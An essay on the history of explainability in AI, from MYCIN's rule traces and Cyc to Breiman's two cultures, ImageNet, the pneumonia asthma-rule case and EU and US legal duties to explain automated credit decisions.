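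1. People supplied a model of causes and effects. Low potassium, high calcium and digitalis all increase the heart's "automaticity", the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. That can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of rhythm.
2. People also supplied general principles. One was that if some finding causes a danger that the drug also causes, the doctor should give less of the drug when the finding is present.
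3. XPLAIN searched the model for findings that fitted the principle. It found low potassium and high calcium, and wrote a piece of code for each.
4. It stored every step in a tree that ran from the goal "administer digitalis" down to basic operations.

When the finished adviser asked for the patient's potassium level and the doctor typed "why", the program found the principle behind that question and filled in the details. It replied that low potassium increases automaticity, which may lead to fibrillation, and that digitalis also increases automaticity, so the program reduces the dose if potassium is low. When the doctor then asked about calcium, the program gave a shorter answer that pointed out the similarity to potassium.

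A programmer could have typed these sentences in by hand, but Swartout objected that such "canned" text can stop matching the code. In XPLAIN the code and its justification came from the same principle, so the program could faithfully explain why its code was there as well as what the code did. This was a real advance on MYCIN. But people still had to write the causal model and the principles, and the explanations could go no deeper than those. XPLAIN also reproduced only major portions of the old adviser.

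### Leaving the trace behind

A complete justification can be as unhelpful as a bare trace if it is too long. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981), in *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems*, addressed this by giving each concept a complexity rating. Users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10, and the program mentioned only intermediate concepts rated from the user's level to two points above it. A user at level 3 who asked how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones was told that the gland raises blood calcium, which causes the stones. If the user asked for more detail, the program added the breakdown of bone and the calcium in the urine. The program skipped steps, but everything it printed was part of its chain of reasoning.

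Wick and Thompson argued in *Reconstructive Explanation* that a trace suits the engineers who maintain a system much better than its users, and that a good explanation often has to reorganize the reasoning substantially and add information. They therefore treated explanation as a separate problem, which a program solves using both its own knowledge of the subject and the original reasoning.

A reconstructed explanation no longer records how the program reached its conclusion. Suppose the lender's program refuses a loan using its three rules, and the explanation adds that borrowers with large debts often default when interest rates rise. This may be true and useful, but the program never used it. If it turned out to be false, the explanation would have to change, but the program would still refuse the loan. An applicant contesting the decision could waste a lot of effort disputing the claim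 about interest rates.

Reconstructive explanation thus gave up part of what made MYCIN's explanations trustworthy, even in a system whose rules anyone could print. Post hoc methods for learned models carry the same risk, and the original reasoning is much harder to check in those models.

### What changed auditors' minds

Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, tested which kind of explanation people find convincing. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system for auditing. The three types of explanation were a trace of the reasoning, a justification for it, and an account of the overall strategy. Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justification changed the auditors' attitudes the most.

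This finding supports Clancey's and Swartout's view that the trace leaves out something users want. But the study was a small laboratory one, and it measured persuasion, so an auditor who accepted bad advice because the justification sounded good would count as a success. Ye and Johnson expected their results to carry over to other fields where decisions are consequential, depend on judgment, and are hard to verify. A convincing but wrong justification would also do the most harm in those fields.

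### Names that suggest understanding

All the explanations so far rely on English words, and the computer scientist Drew McDermott thought that researchers in his own field, AI, were fooling themselves with such words. In a passage from *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976), reproduced in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he complains about researchers who call the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He says such a researcher is "merely begging the question" and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". He advised them to call the loop "G0034" and see if anyone still believed that it understood anything.

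The essay *Truly Part of You* discusses another of his examples, a network that represents happiness as a state of mind by linking the symbol HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND. Renaming the second symbol leaves IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which looks much less impressive.

The same trick works on the lender's rules. If a programmer replaces "overstretched" with "dishonest" throughout, the program will refuse the same people but print that they are dishonest. Each step of the trace still corresponds to a step of the computation, but this faithfulness doesn't extend to the wording, because the meanings of the words play no part in the computation.

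MYCIN's builders used the term "significance" for more and more purposes, until it covered both evidence of infection and cultures free of contamination. The program kept giving correct answers, but its rules became harder to understand. Clancey also points out that the knowledge base didn't include the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium. As a young researcher, he had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". By 1993 he thought a more accurate label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know".

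A careful reader can catch some bad names by looking up the rules that conclude them. The rule for "dishonest", for example, contains only a condition about debt and income. This doesn't work for facts the user types in, because no rule defines them. One of Swartout's users struggled to decide whether a patient's "renal function" was "stable", because the patient's kidneys were working badly but no worse than before.

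### Thousands of changing rules

R1, later known as XCON, had thousands of rules, compared with MYCIN's hundreds. John McDermott's *The Formative Years* describes how it checked customers' orders for VAX-11 computers at the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer manufacturer. It worked out what was missing or incompatible in each order and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components fitted together. DEC's manufacturing organization used it regularly from January 1980, so it was a commercial success, unlike MYCIN.

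According to Wright (1993), the most serious drawback of DEC's system was the effort of keeping its rules current, consistent and valid. DEC estimated that 40–50% of the product knowledge changed every year, and by some estimates the system had as many as 6,000 rules. If the rules changed at the same rate, engineers had to revise 2,400 to 3,000 of them a year, or about ten every working day. DEC eventually developed a new rule-based language, RIME, to make the system's successor easier to maintain.

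XCON's performance remained satisfactory, and any engineer could read any single rule, but it was difficult to predict how changing one rule would affect the rest. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981) had reported the same problem on a smaller scale in MYCIN, whose rules were difficult to modify for people who hadn't written them. When Clancey's group converted the rules for NEOMYCIN, they spent many hours with the original authors working out what the clauses were for.

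### Symbolic answers that nobody can read

Some symbolic systems, such as chess endgame tables, are unreadable even though they never change and contain no mistakes. To make a table, a program lists every possible position with a few given pieces, marks the checkmates, and works backwards until it has the result of every position with best play. A computer can then play perfectly by looking up each move. The table is entirely symbolic and the trace of a decision is one line long, but neither contains a plan or principle that a player could learn from.

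The British AI researcher Donald Michie used chess endings to develop his idea of the "human window". People can follow a program's method only if it requires no more memory and calculation than they can manage. An endgame table requires too much memory, and a program that searches millions of positions before each move requires too much calculation. Michie wanted designers to keep systems inside the window when people had to supervise them.

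Mathematics has an even larger example. In 2016 Heule, Kullmann and Marek settled the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, which asks whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. Their computer proof of the impossibility took up about 200 terabytes, or 100 billion pages at 2,000 characters a page. Each step is simple logic, and a program checked the proof, so its correctness is not in doubt. But the proof doesn't help a reader understand why the colouring first becomes impossible at 7,825, just as the tetracycline rule didn't give Clancey the reason behind it.

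### Faults that people can find

Defenders of symbolic systems can accept much of this and still reply that someone can find and repair a visible fault. Wallis and Shortliffe's list of purposes for explanations begins with examining the program's reasoning when errors arise during development. Wick and Thompson also accepted that traces were useful to engineers.

The critics' own work supports the reply. Because Clancey could read Rule 535 and ask its writers about it, he could discover that its age condition was there to prevent a silly question. The old digitalis program listed thyroid function and advanced age among the things that make a patient sensitive to the drug. Swartout's group later decided that this was a mistake, since both tend to slow the kidneys' removal of the drug rather than make the heart more sensitive. When NEOMYCIN's explanations failed to fit together, Hasling and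 colleagues traced the problem to two functions they had left in ordinary code, and rewrote them as tasks and metarules.

In all these cases, though, the people making the repairs had built the systems or could talk to those who had. An outsider could easily have found a rule but would have had much more trouble changing it safely. Someone who noticed that being over 17 is no evidence of *Diplococcus* might reasonably delete that condition from Rule 535. MYCIN would then start asking whether small children were alcoholics, and the trace would show the shorter rule working as written.

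## Why did the field move from written rules to statistical learning?

Usually, only the few people who had written a rule base could change it safely. A "knowledge engineer" built an expert system by interviewing a specialist, turning the answers into rules, running the program on test cases and taking its mistakes back to the specialist. Each new subject needed another specialist and another round of interviews. Builders called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, and faster computers did little to relieve it.

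Vulcan, a company owned by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, later ran Project Halo, in which it paid three experienced teams to encode 70 pages of a first-year college chemistry syllabus so that their programs could answer exam questions. The programs answered between 30 and 50 per cent of them correctly. According to Xconomy's *Vulcan’s “Digital Aristotle” Moves Toward Vision of Computers that Answer Scientific Questions*, the encoding cost about $10,000 a page.

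The anthropologist Diana Forsythe, who did fieldwork among knowledge engineers, traced the problem to how the engineers studied experts, whereas the word "bottleneck" suggests that the only difficulty is getting knowledge out of the expert's head. In *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993), she reports that the engineers used the word "work" very selectively and were just as selective when they studied the work of experts, so their programs contained an incomplete version of the job and failed in real settings. Roy, in *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, thinks Forsythe focused too narrowly on the engineers, because any formal scheme for representing knowledge commits its users to certain categories and ways of reasoning, and some of the distortion therefore came from the notation. MYCIN's history supports both explanations, since its doctors often couldn't justify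 rules they followed, and its rule format had no place for the reasons anyway.

Missing knowledge made the programs brittle, meaning they worked inside their subject and failed absurdly just outside it. The lender's three rules would not reject an applicant who died last week but had always paid on time, because no rule checked whether the applicant was alive. The more rules a company added to cover such cases, the more it had to maintain, as DEC found with XCON.

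The market for expert systems grew very quickly in the early 1980s and then collapsed. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, warned about "unrealistic expectations" while it was still growing. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *Neurons Spike Back*, a history based partly on interviews, blame the systems' complexity and limited performance, but also the hardware. Vendors had to sell the software with very expensive specialized workstations, called LISP machines, just as personal computers were becoming popular. Vayre (2022) treats AI as a science separately from AI as a business, which is useful here because a company can go bankrupt over the price of its computers regardless of how good its rules are.

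### Cyc

Douglas Lenat tried to fix brittleness by writing down common sense. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) describes the project, which he and Mary Shepherd began in 1984, as an expert system whose domain is all everyday objects and actions. Cyc's axioms include the facts that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table isn't a table.

Lenat chose to write these by hand because he saw no way for a program to learn them. Take the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence". To work out who "they" are, a reader already has to know something about police and demonstrators, and the answer changes if "feared" becomes "advocated". A program would therefore need common sense to read the text it was supposed to learn common sense from. Lenat planned to break this circle by writing a million axioms by hand.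 The program would then learn much of the rest from text, starting in the mid-1990s.

By 1995 Lenat's team had spent a person-century on Cyc and entered about a million axioms, and he wrote that it was moving towards the transition away from writing them by hand. People were still writing axioms in 2023, when *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) put the total at tens of millions of hand-written assertions and 2,000 person-years. The team had avoided writing many more by using general rules. For example, it would have taken about a hundred million rules to state separately that a moose is not a mouse, and so on for every pair of the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. The team instead loaded the biological classification and added a single rule that two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other.

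Cyc's explanations went deeper than MYCIN's. Lenat and Marcus give the example of asking whether someone watching their daughter take her first step is smiling. The program assumes the person is not smiling and combines this assumption with its axioms until it reaches a contradiction. The axioms are that a daughter is one of your children, people love their children, a first step is a significant accomplishment, people are happy when someone they love accomplishes something, and happy people smile. The program can print this chain in answer to "why?", along with the source of every axiom. Each axiom is only true by default, so the chain is a strong argument rather than a proof.

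Lenat also dropped certainty factors, the numbers that MYCIN's builders had argued over. He thought they became unmanageable once dozens of people were making them up for hundreds of thousands of rules. Cyc can record that one assertion is less likely than another, and it compares the arguments for and against a conclusion.

Speed was a serious problem for Cyc because its logic had to be rich enough to express almost anything people say. The team eventually built more than 1,100 specialized reasoning modules, such as one for balancing chemical equations. Cyc also had a general theorem prover as a last resort, but Lenat noticed that over a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out. The team turned it off in about 2013, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

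Cyc found some customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies and give a chain of reasoning for each choice. Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, was also one of the three Halo teams. But Cardon and colleagues call Cyc an unfinished masterpiece that everyone in AI admired "but no one used". Lenat's main bet, that a program could not learn common sense until people had written a large part of it down, was wrong. Language models trained on ordinary text now routinely work out who "they" are in sentences like his without hand-written axioms about demonstrators, though they lack Cyc's record of sources.

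### What the speech contests measured

Speech recognition was one of the first fields in which learning clearly beat hand-coded knowledge. Given a recording A, a statistical recognizer looks for the sequence of words W with the highest value of

P(A | W) × P(W)

The first term is the probability that a person saying W would produce those sounds. Researchers usually estimated it with a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of unobserved states, each with its own probabilities for the sound it produces and the state that follows. The second term, P(W), is the probability of the words, which researchers estimated by counting word sequences in text. "Two missed payments" and "too missed payments" sound identical, but the first gets a much higher P(W), so the system can choose it without a handwritten rule about numerals.

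Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, recalls a competition in the 1970s, sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which such models beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. It wasn't quite that tidy. The most successful program in 1976, Carnegie Mellon's Harpy, searched a large network that its builders had compiled from hand-written grammar and pronunciations. Hidden Markov models took over during the 1980s, and later in that decade DARPA had laboratories test their programs on the same recordings. The usual score was the word error rate:

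(S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the program replaced with other words, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number the speaker said. If a clerk says "refuse the loan" and the program writes "refuse a loan", the error rate is one third.

This score depends only on the program's output. A recognizer that could explain every word it chose would score the same as one that couldn't, if they made the same number of mistakes. A team that spent six months on explanations would probably fall behind one that spent them reducing errors. The raters in the MYCIN evaluation had also seen only prescriptions. Shared tests became the normal way to compare learning methods. Breiman (2001) says in *Statistical Modeling* that the machine learning community judged any model by its predictive accuracy.

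After years of inflated promises, a common test set made it much harder to exaggerate what a system could do, and a computer could do the marking. Explanations are harder to score because there is no single correct one to compare them with. Halo's examiners did mark the programs' printed justifications, but they had to read them to do so.

### Machine learning that people could read

Researchers could stop writing rules by hand and still have rules that people could read. In the 1980s, many wanted programs that learned from data and expressed what they had learned in a form people could follow.

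Ryszard Michalski made this a requirement in his 1983 comprehensibility postulate. A program that generalizes from examples should produce symbolic descriptions similar in meaning and structure to those a human expert might produce from the same examples. Each part of a description should be a single "chunk" of information that a person can put directly into ordinary language. A learned rule about "overstretched" applicants could meet this standard, but a list of 10,000 weights could not, however accurate.

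Donald Michie, who had proposed the "human window", graded learning systems by three criteria in 1988:

| Criterion | What the system must do | In the lender's case |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Use data to improve its performance on later data | It predicts losses better after fitting to old loans |
| Strong | Also state what it has learned in explicit symbolic form | It prints a decision tree with a debt threshold of 0.47 |
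| Ultra-strong | Also state it in a form that people can use effectively themselves | A loan officer who studies the tree makes better decisions without the program |

The benchmarks tested only the weak criterion. Researchers can check the strong criterion by looking at the output, but the ultra-strong criterion requires an experiment on people, and nobody ran one for about thirty years.

The data were also changing. Cardon and colleagues describe how, from the early 1990s, learning programs received fewer inputs with names and known relationships, and more long lists of numbers. Michalski's chunks were feasible when the inputs were income and missed payments, but nothing in a grid of pixels has a name yet. Bau adds that readable methods didn't scale as well as opaque ones when the internet brought much more data. In language modelling, for example, advocates of decision trees reported that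 the trees performed worse than n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it.

### Breiman's two cultures

Leo Breiman came to statistics after thirteen years of consulting on problems such as forecasting ozone over Los Angeles. He had learned from that work to judge a model by how well it predicted new cases. He argued that his profession had two cultures. People in the data modeling culture assume that a fairly simple process, such as a linear equation plus random noise, produces the data. They estimate the parameters of that process and draw conclusions from them. People in the algorithmic modeling culture treat the process as unknown and look for any function that predicts well. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the data modeling culture.

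Breiman did not object to readable models. He co-invented a standard method for learning decision trees, and he once showed a group of Colorado judges a large tree about delays in criminal trials that identified one district as slow. As he left, he heard one judge tell another that he had known those guys "were dragging their feet". Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. He gave his random forests, which grow many partly randomized trees and combine their predictions by vote, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. On handwritten ZIP code digits, a forest had an error rate of 6.2%, compared with 17.1% for a single tree. The improvement on a diabetes data set was much smaller, from 25.3% to 24.2%.

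Breiman argued for using the forest anyway because a readable model can give a clear but wrong account of the data. He used records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died, with 19 variables for each. Logistic regression, a standard readable model for yes-or-no outcomes, had an error rate of 17.4%, and a forest had one of 12.3%. The regression's coefficients suggested that variables 7 and 11 were the most important. But a regression that used only those two had an error rate of 22.9%, worse than the 20.6% from predicting that everyone survives.

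To find out which variables the forest relied on, Breiman scrambled the values of one variable at a time and measured how much the error rose. The error rose most for variables 12 and 17, and a forest using either of them alone had an error of 14.3%. He concluded that "the goal is not interpretability, but accurate information".

The example shows that readable coefficients can mislead, though the difference between 17.4% and 12.3% comes to only about eight patients. The forest's ranking of variables tells a doctor what matters across all the patients, but it doesn't explain the prediction for an individual patient, which comes from a vote among many trees. *Reflections on Breiman's Two Cultures of Statistical Modeling* agrees with Breiman about prediction but says he was wrong to dismiss Bayesian methods, which don't have to assume that the fitted model is true.

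### ImageNet in 2012

The decisive test for computer vision was the 2012 ImageNet contest. Researchers led by Fei-Fei Li had collected millions of images from the internet and paid thousands of online workers to label them. The contest used about 1.2 million of these images, in 1,000 categories, for training. Each program could make five guesses per test image, and its top-5 error was the share of images for which all five were wrong.

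Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a deep neural network, later called AlexNet, in the 2012 ImageNet competition and reported a top-5 error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Other entrants used features that people had designed over many years to detect patterns such as edges and corners. AlexNet learned its features from the pixels, and its early layers came to detect edges without anyone programming them to.

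A vision researcher whom Cardon and colleagues interviewed anonymously in 2018 remembered the announcement of AlexNet's victory as a shock. His colleagues believed that "you have to know how to explain why" you build a system in a particular way, and then someone with a "big black box" beat them all. He was referring to designers' explanations of their design choices. The older vision systems didn't print a trace like MYCIN's either, so the field lost designers' understanding of their features rather than a program's ability to answer "why?".

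### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, sees the same pattern in chess, Go, speech and vision. Researchers build their own knowledge into a program, which is satisfying and helps in the short term, but progress then levels off. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which uses much more computation for search and learning. Sutton argues that this happens because computation keeps getting cheaper, while researchers tend to plan as if the amount available were fixed. He also thinks the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so people should build in only the methods for discovering that complexity. Cyc is a near-perfect example of what he advises against, though he doesn't mention it.

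The blogger Beren explains the lesson by comparing the prices of human labor and computing. Any system needs a certain amount of effort to reach a given level of performance, and either people or machines can supply it. In the 1980s computing was so expensive that using human labor made more economic sense, and hand-built systems were the state of the art. As computing became cheaper, the advantage shifted to machines. The natural world also has a seemingly endless number of rare complications. Each one requires more work from a rule writer, whereas a larger network trained on more data can learn many of them at once.

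Sutton's argument is the best general explanation of why hand-coding lost, but it is not quite an argument against symbols. One of his main examples is Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by massive search through explicit positions, a GOFAI technique. Sutton objects to building in human knowledge, though he allows some of it, noting that modern vision networks have convolution built in (they apply the same small filter all over an image). DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that computation plus general methods keeps winning but asks for what range of problems this holds.

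Sutton's essay never discusses explanation. He judges methods by how well they perform, so his examples show what happens when performance is the goal, but not whether a hospital or a lender should have the same goal.

### Did the better method simply win?

Practitioners often tell this history as a contest that neural networks won because they worked better, while sociologists have studied who set the terms of the contest. The earliest dispute was over the perceptron, a simple neural network that Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a single-layer perceptron couldn't compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. In the official version, the proof showed that neural networks were a dead end, and researchers sensibly gave them up.

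In a sociological study of the controversy, Olazaran argues that this version was a product of symbolic AI's rise and its need for legitimacy. Researchers at the time could interpret the results in different ways, and people rewrote the official history after neural networks revived in the late 1980s. Money also mattered, and Cardon and colleagues cite an estimate that a small circle at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of the AI research funding from two military agencies between 1964 and 1974. In *One AI or Many?*, an essay on The Daily Papert, Papert complained that the standard history gave him a part in a fairy tale about two sister sciences.

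Cardon and colleagues found a similar struggle within machine learning. From about 1995 to 2007, conferences often rejected papers on neural networks. Many researchers preferred support vector machines, which worked very well on small data sets. Their training problem is also convex, so training can't get stuck in a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Neural networks offer no such guarantee. Yann LeCun, one of the main defenders of neural networks, replied that if a method works without the guarantee, the theory is at fault. When a major conference turned down his group's papers in 2007, the group held its own meeting at a nearby hotel and drove participants there.

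On this account, supporters of neural networks had to persuade their field to care less about guarantees and intelligibility and more about predictions on large, messy data sets. They also needed such data sets to become available. LeCun's early work on ZIP codes used 9,298 images, while ImageNet grew to 14 million. By 2009, graphics processors could also train a network up to 70 times faster.

Cardon and colleagues are right that the method alone doesn't explain the timing of the shift. According to their interviewee, when the 2012 test results were announced, Li asked LeCun whether these networks were really so different from the ones he had invented in the 1980s, and he told her that they were exactly the same. But the paper also claims that the shift did not result from the validity of one scientific model over another. That is hard to accept for 2012, when the winner led by almost 11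 percentage points on a test that the losing teams had chosen to enter.

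## What was lost, and how much does it matter?

The ImageNet contest measured how much better neural networks were, but no contest measured what people gave up to use them. The lender's program shows most of that loss. People can do four things with its three written rules that are difficult with a large network.

| What people can do | With the lender's three rules | With a large neural network |
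|---|---|---|
| Follow a decision | The program prints the rules it ran | Someone can record the whole computation, but it consists of millions of multiplications |
| Repair one part | A programmer changes "half" to "a third" in Rule 2 and leaves the other rules alone | Retraining adjusts many weights at once and may change unrelated decisions |
| Look for faults before use | A manager reads the rules and strikes out a bad one | The manager has to try out cases and watch the results |
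| Contest a decision | The applicant proves that two of the three missed payments were the bank's mistake, so Rule 1 no longer applies | The applicant doesn't know which facts mattered |

These abilities were less impressive in practice than they look in a table. MYCIN's traces didn't show why a rule was correct, and outsiders had trouble changing its rules safely. Learning from data doesn't necessarily destroy the abilities, since a small learned tree keeps nearly all of them. No readable program ever recognized faces well, so learned systems didn't replace one. The losses matter most where a readable model would do the job reasonably well but an unreadable one would do it better, as with the pneumonia models researchers had to choose between in the 1990s.

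### The asthma rule

Pneumonia kills some patients and is mild in others. Treating mild cases at home saves money and is safer for patients, because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that used several statistical and machine learning methods to try to predict which patients were at low risk.

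One of the methods was a rule learner, a program that finds IF-THEN rules in data. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives two of its rules. A patient under 23 with a blood oxygen reading above 47.5 is at low risk, and a patient whose systolic blood pressure is below 60 is at high risk. Doctors would expect both rules, but the program also learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia.

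Patients with asthma who came in with pneumonia did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because they usually went straight to intensive care and the treatment there worked well. A model that used this pattern to decide who could be discharged would have sent home patients like these, who survived because they were treated in hospital.

The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. They had been trained on the same data, so the researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. The researchers knew several ways to deal with that pattern, such as retraining the networks without the asthma patients or removing asthma from the inputs. But they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody had thought of. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive especially intensive care, and a network could have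 learned to treat pregnancy as protective.

The team therefore decided to use only models that people could understand, such as logistic regression. The regression had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but someone could fix that by changing a single negative weight to zero or a positive number.

The account of this decision comes from a team member writing about twenty years later. Ambrosino and colleagues don't print the asthma rule. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997), the project's main comparison of methods, doesn't print it either, but it calls the black-box nature of neural networks a weakness because it is hard to inspect what a network has learned or to add medical knowledge to it. The asthma pattern itself is better documented, since Caruana's group later found it again in the same patient records.

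### How much accuracy did the team give up?

Caruana and colleagues report that on one data set the neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC, or "area under the curve", is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

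Those figures match the results in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), a study of 2,287 patients in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax. Its models predicted any "dire outcome", which included death, severe complications and some admissions to intensive care. Two other results in the study make the network's 0.09 lead over the regression less impressive. The rule learner scored 0.851 with only 35 rules, not significantly worse than the network's 0.863. And the regression scored 0.828 when trained on 1,200 patients, but only 0.774 when trained on all 1,601. More data shouldn't make a model that much worse, and the researchers suspected their method of choosing variables.

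The 1997 study used a larger set of records, from 14,199 patients at 78 American hospitals. The researchers trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Instead of AUC, they used a measure closer to the decision at hand: they selected the patients each model rated most likely to survive and counted how many had died. When they selected about 30% of the patients, fewer than 1.5% of those selected had died, for every model. When they selected anywhere from 10% to 60%, the models' error rates stayed within one percentage point of each other. The researchers calculated that they would need at least 27,000 test patients, and in some comparisons over two million, to reliably tell logistic regression apart from the other models.

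On this evidence, the team lost very little by choosing a readable model. The rule learner's models in the 1997 study were still long, with between 90 and 427 rules, so few doctors would have read a whole model in one sitting. But a reader can notice a rule about asthma in a list of 200 and judge it without understanding the other 199.

### Why testing did not reveal the problem

Machine learning researchers normally test a model on patients it hasn't seen. Here that test would have made the asthma pattern look like a strength, because the test patients with asthma had received the same intensive care as those in the training data. A model that rated them as low risk would therefore have predicted their survival more accurately.

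The researchers knew the general difficulty. All the patients in the 1997 data had been in hospital, and the paper says that using such data to send people home requires assuming that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. The 2005 study relied on a similar assumption when it estimated that doctors who followed its neural network's advice would admit 42.6% of patients instead of 59.2%, which could save about $1.5 billion a year in American emergency departments. Of the 394 test patients the network selected for treatment at home, only five had a dire outcome. But 132 of the 394 had been treated in hospital, and nobody could know how they would have done at home.

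Cooper and colleagues listed this assumption and called their estimate preliminary. The asthma rule was more useful than a general warning because it identified a group of patients for whom the assumption was false.

### The same patients twenty years later

Caruana's group reanalyzed the data on the 14,199 patients using a newer kind of readable model, the generalized additive model, or GAM. A GAM adds up one curve per input, and each curve is plotted separately, so a doctor can see how the predicted risk changes with age from 18 to 106. The group also tried a version with ten extra terms for pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer. The table shows the AUCs from both data sets.

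| Model | Dire outcomes, 2,287 patients | Deaths, 14,199 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.863 | About 0.86 |
| Rule learner | 0.851 | Not reported |
| Logistic regression | 0.774 | 0.843 |
| Random forest | Not tested | 0.846 |
| GAM | Not tested | 0.854 |
| GAM with pairs | Not tested | 0.857 |

The GAM with pairs was about as accurate as the neural network the team had rejected, and it had learned that asthma lowers risk. It had also learned that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower risk. The researchers suspected that these patients, like asthma patients, get treatment earlier or more aggressively. An expert can repair the model by deleting or redrawing a curve.

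This result supports the team's original caution, since the data contained more misleading patterns than the one they had found. But according to Caruana's talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the old rule learner had no rules about chest pain or heart disease, although the network had probably learned those patterns. The team could therefore tell from the rules that the network might be dangerous, but not what it had learned.

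Repairs can also fail in ways that are easy to miss. The pneumonia records include wheezing as well as asthma, so a model retrained without asthma as an input could learn much of the same pattern from wheezing. Editing the asthma curve in a finished GAM does not change the other curves, which may already contain some of the asthma effect.

The asthma rule is right for some purposes. In the slides for a talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) points out that the unedited model is the right one for a health insurer. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die given the care they usually get, and with that care asthma patients really do die less often. A doctor deciding whether to provide that care needs to know the risk without it. To recognize the rule as dangerous, a reader had to know what the model was for and how hospitals treat asthma, and the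 model included neither fact.

### What the law requires

The pneumonia researchers were looking for faults in a model before anyone used it. Someone who has already been refused because of a model's output instead needs grounds for an appeal, and lawmakers have mostly dealt with explanations for that purpose.

In the United States, lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender must either give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell them they can ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. According to the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered, and listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection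 Bureau told lenders that a model's complexity did not excuse them from giving specific and accurate reasons.

The commentary also suggests ways to pick the reasons from a scoring system, such as comparing the applicant with people who barely qualified. The lender's regression predicts a loss of 2 + 4m + 10d, where m is missed payments and d is debt divided by income, and refuses anyone above 15. Suppose people who barely qualified average 1.5 missed payments and debts of 0.6 of their income. Each factor then adds 6 to their predicted loss. For the refused applicant, missed payments add 12 and debt adds 7.5. The differences are 6 and 1.5, so missed payments should come first in the letter.

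The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. American law therefore requires something like a short summary of the trace, without the justification that Clancey's students and Swartout's doctors wanted.

European law goes further. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a case in which a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and that trade secrecy protected the rest. The data it sent her suggested that her credit was good.

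The court ruled that under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A company can't meet this duty by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the computation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It may be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. The lender, for example, could tell its applicant that with one missed payment instead of three, the predicted loss would have been 13.5 and the loan would have been approved.

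Companies can't refuse to explain a decision just by claiming secrecy. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person can see. The right to an explanation can apply to a credit-scoring company even when another business makes the final decision. The court ruled in 2023 that a score counts as an automated decision if the other business "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

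To meet this standard, an explanation has to be both faithful and easy to follow. Neither MYCIN's traces nor Wick and Thompson's reconstructions could guarantee both. But the ruling doesn't require a readable model. A company could find out what one missed payment would have changed by rerunning a black-box model with a different input.

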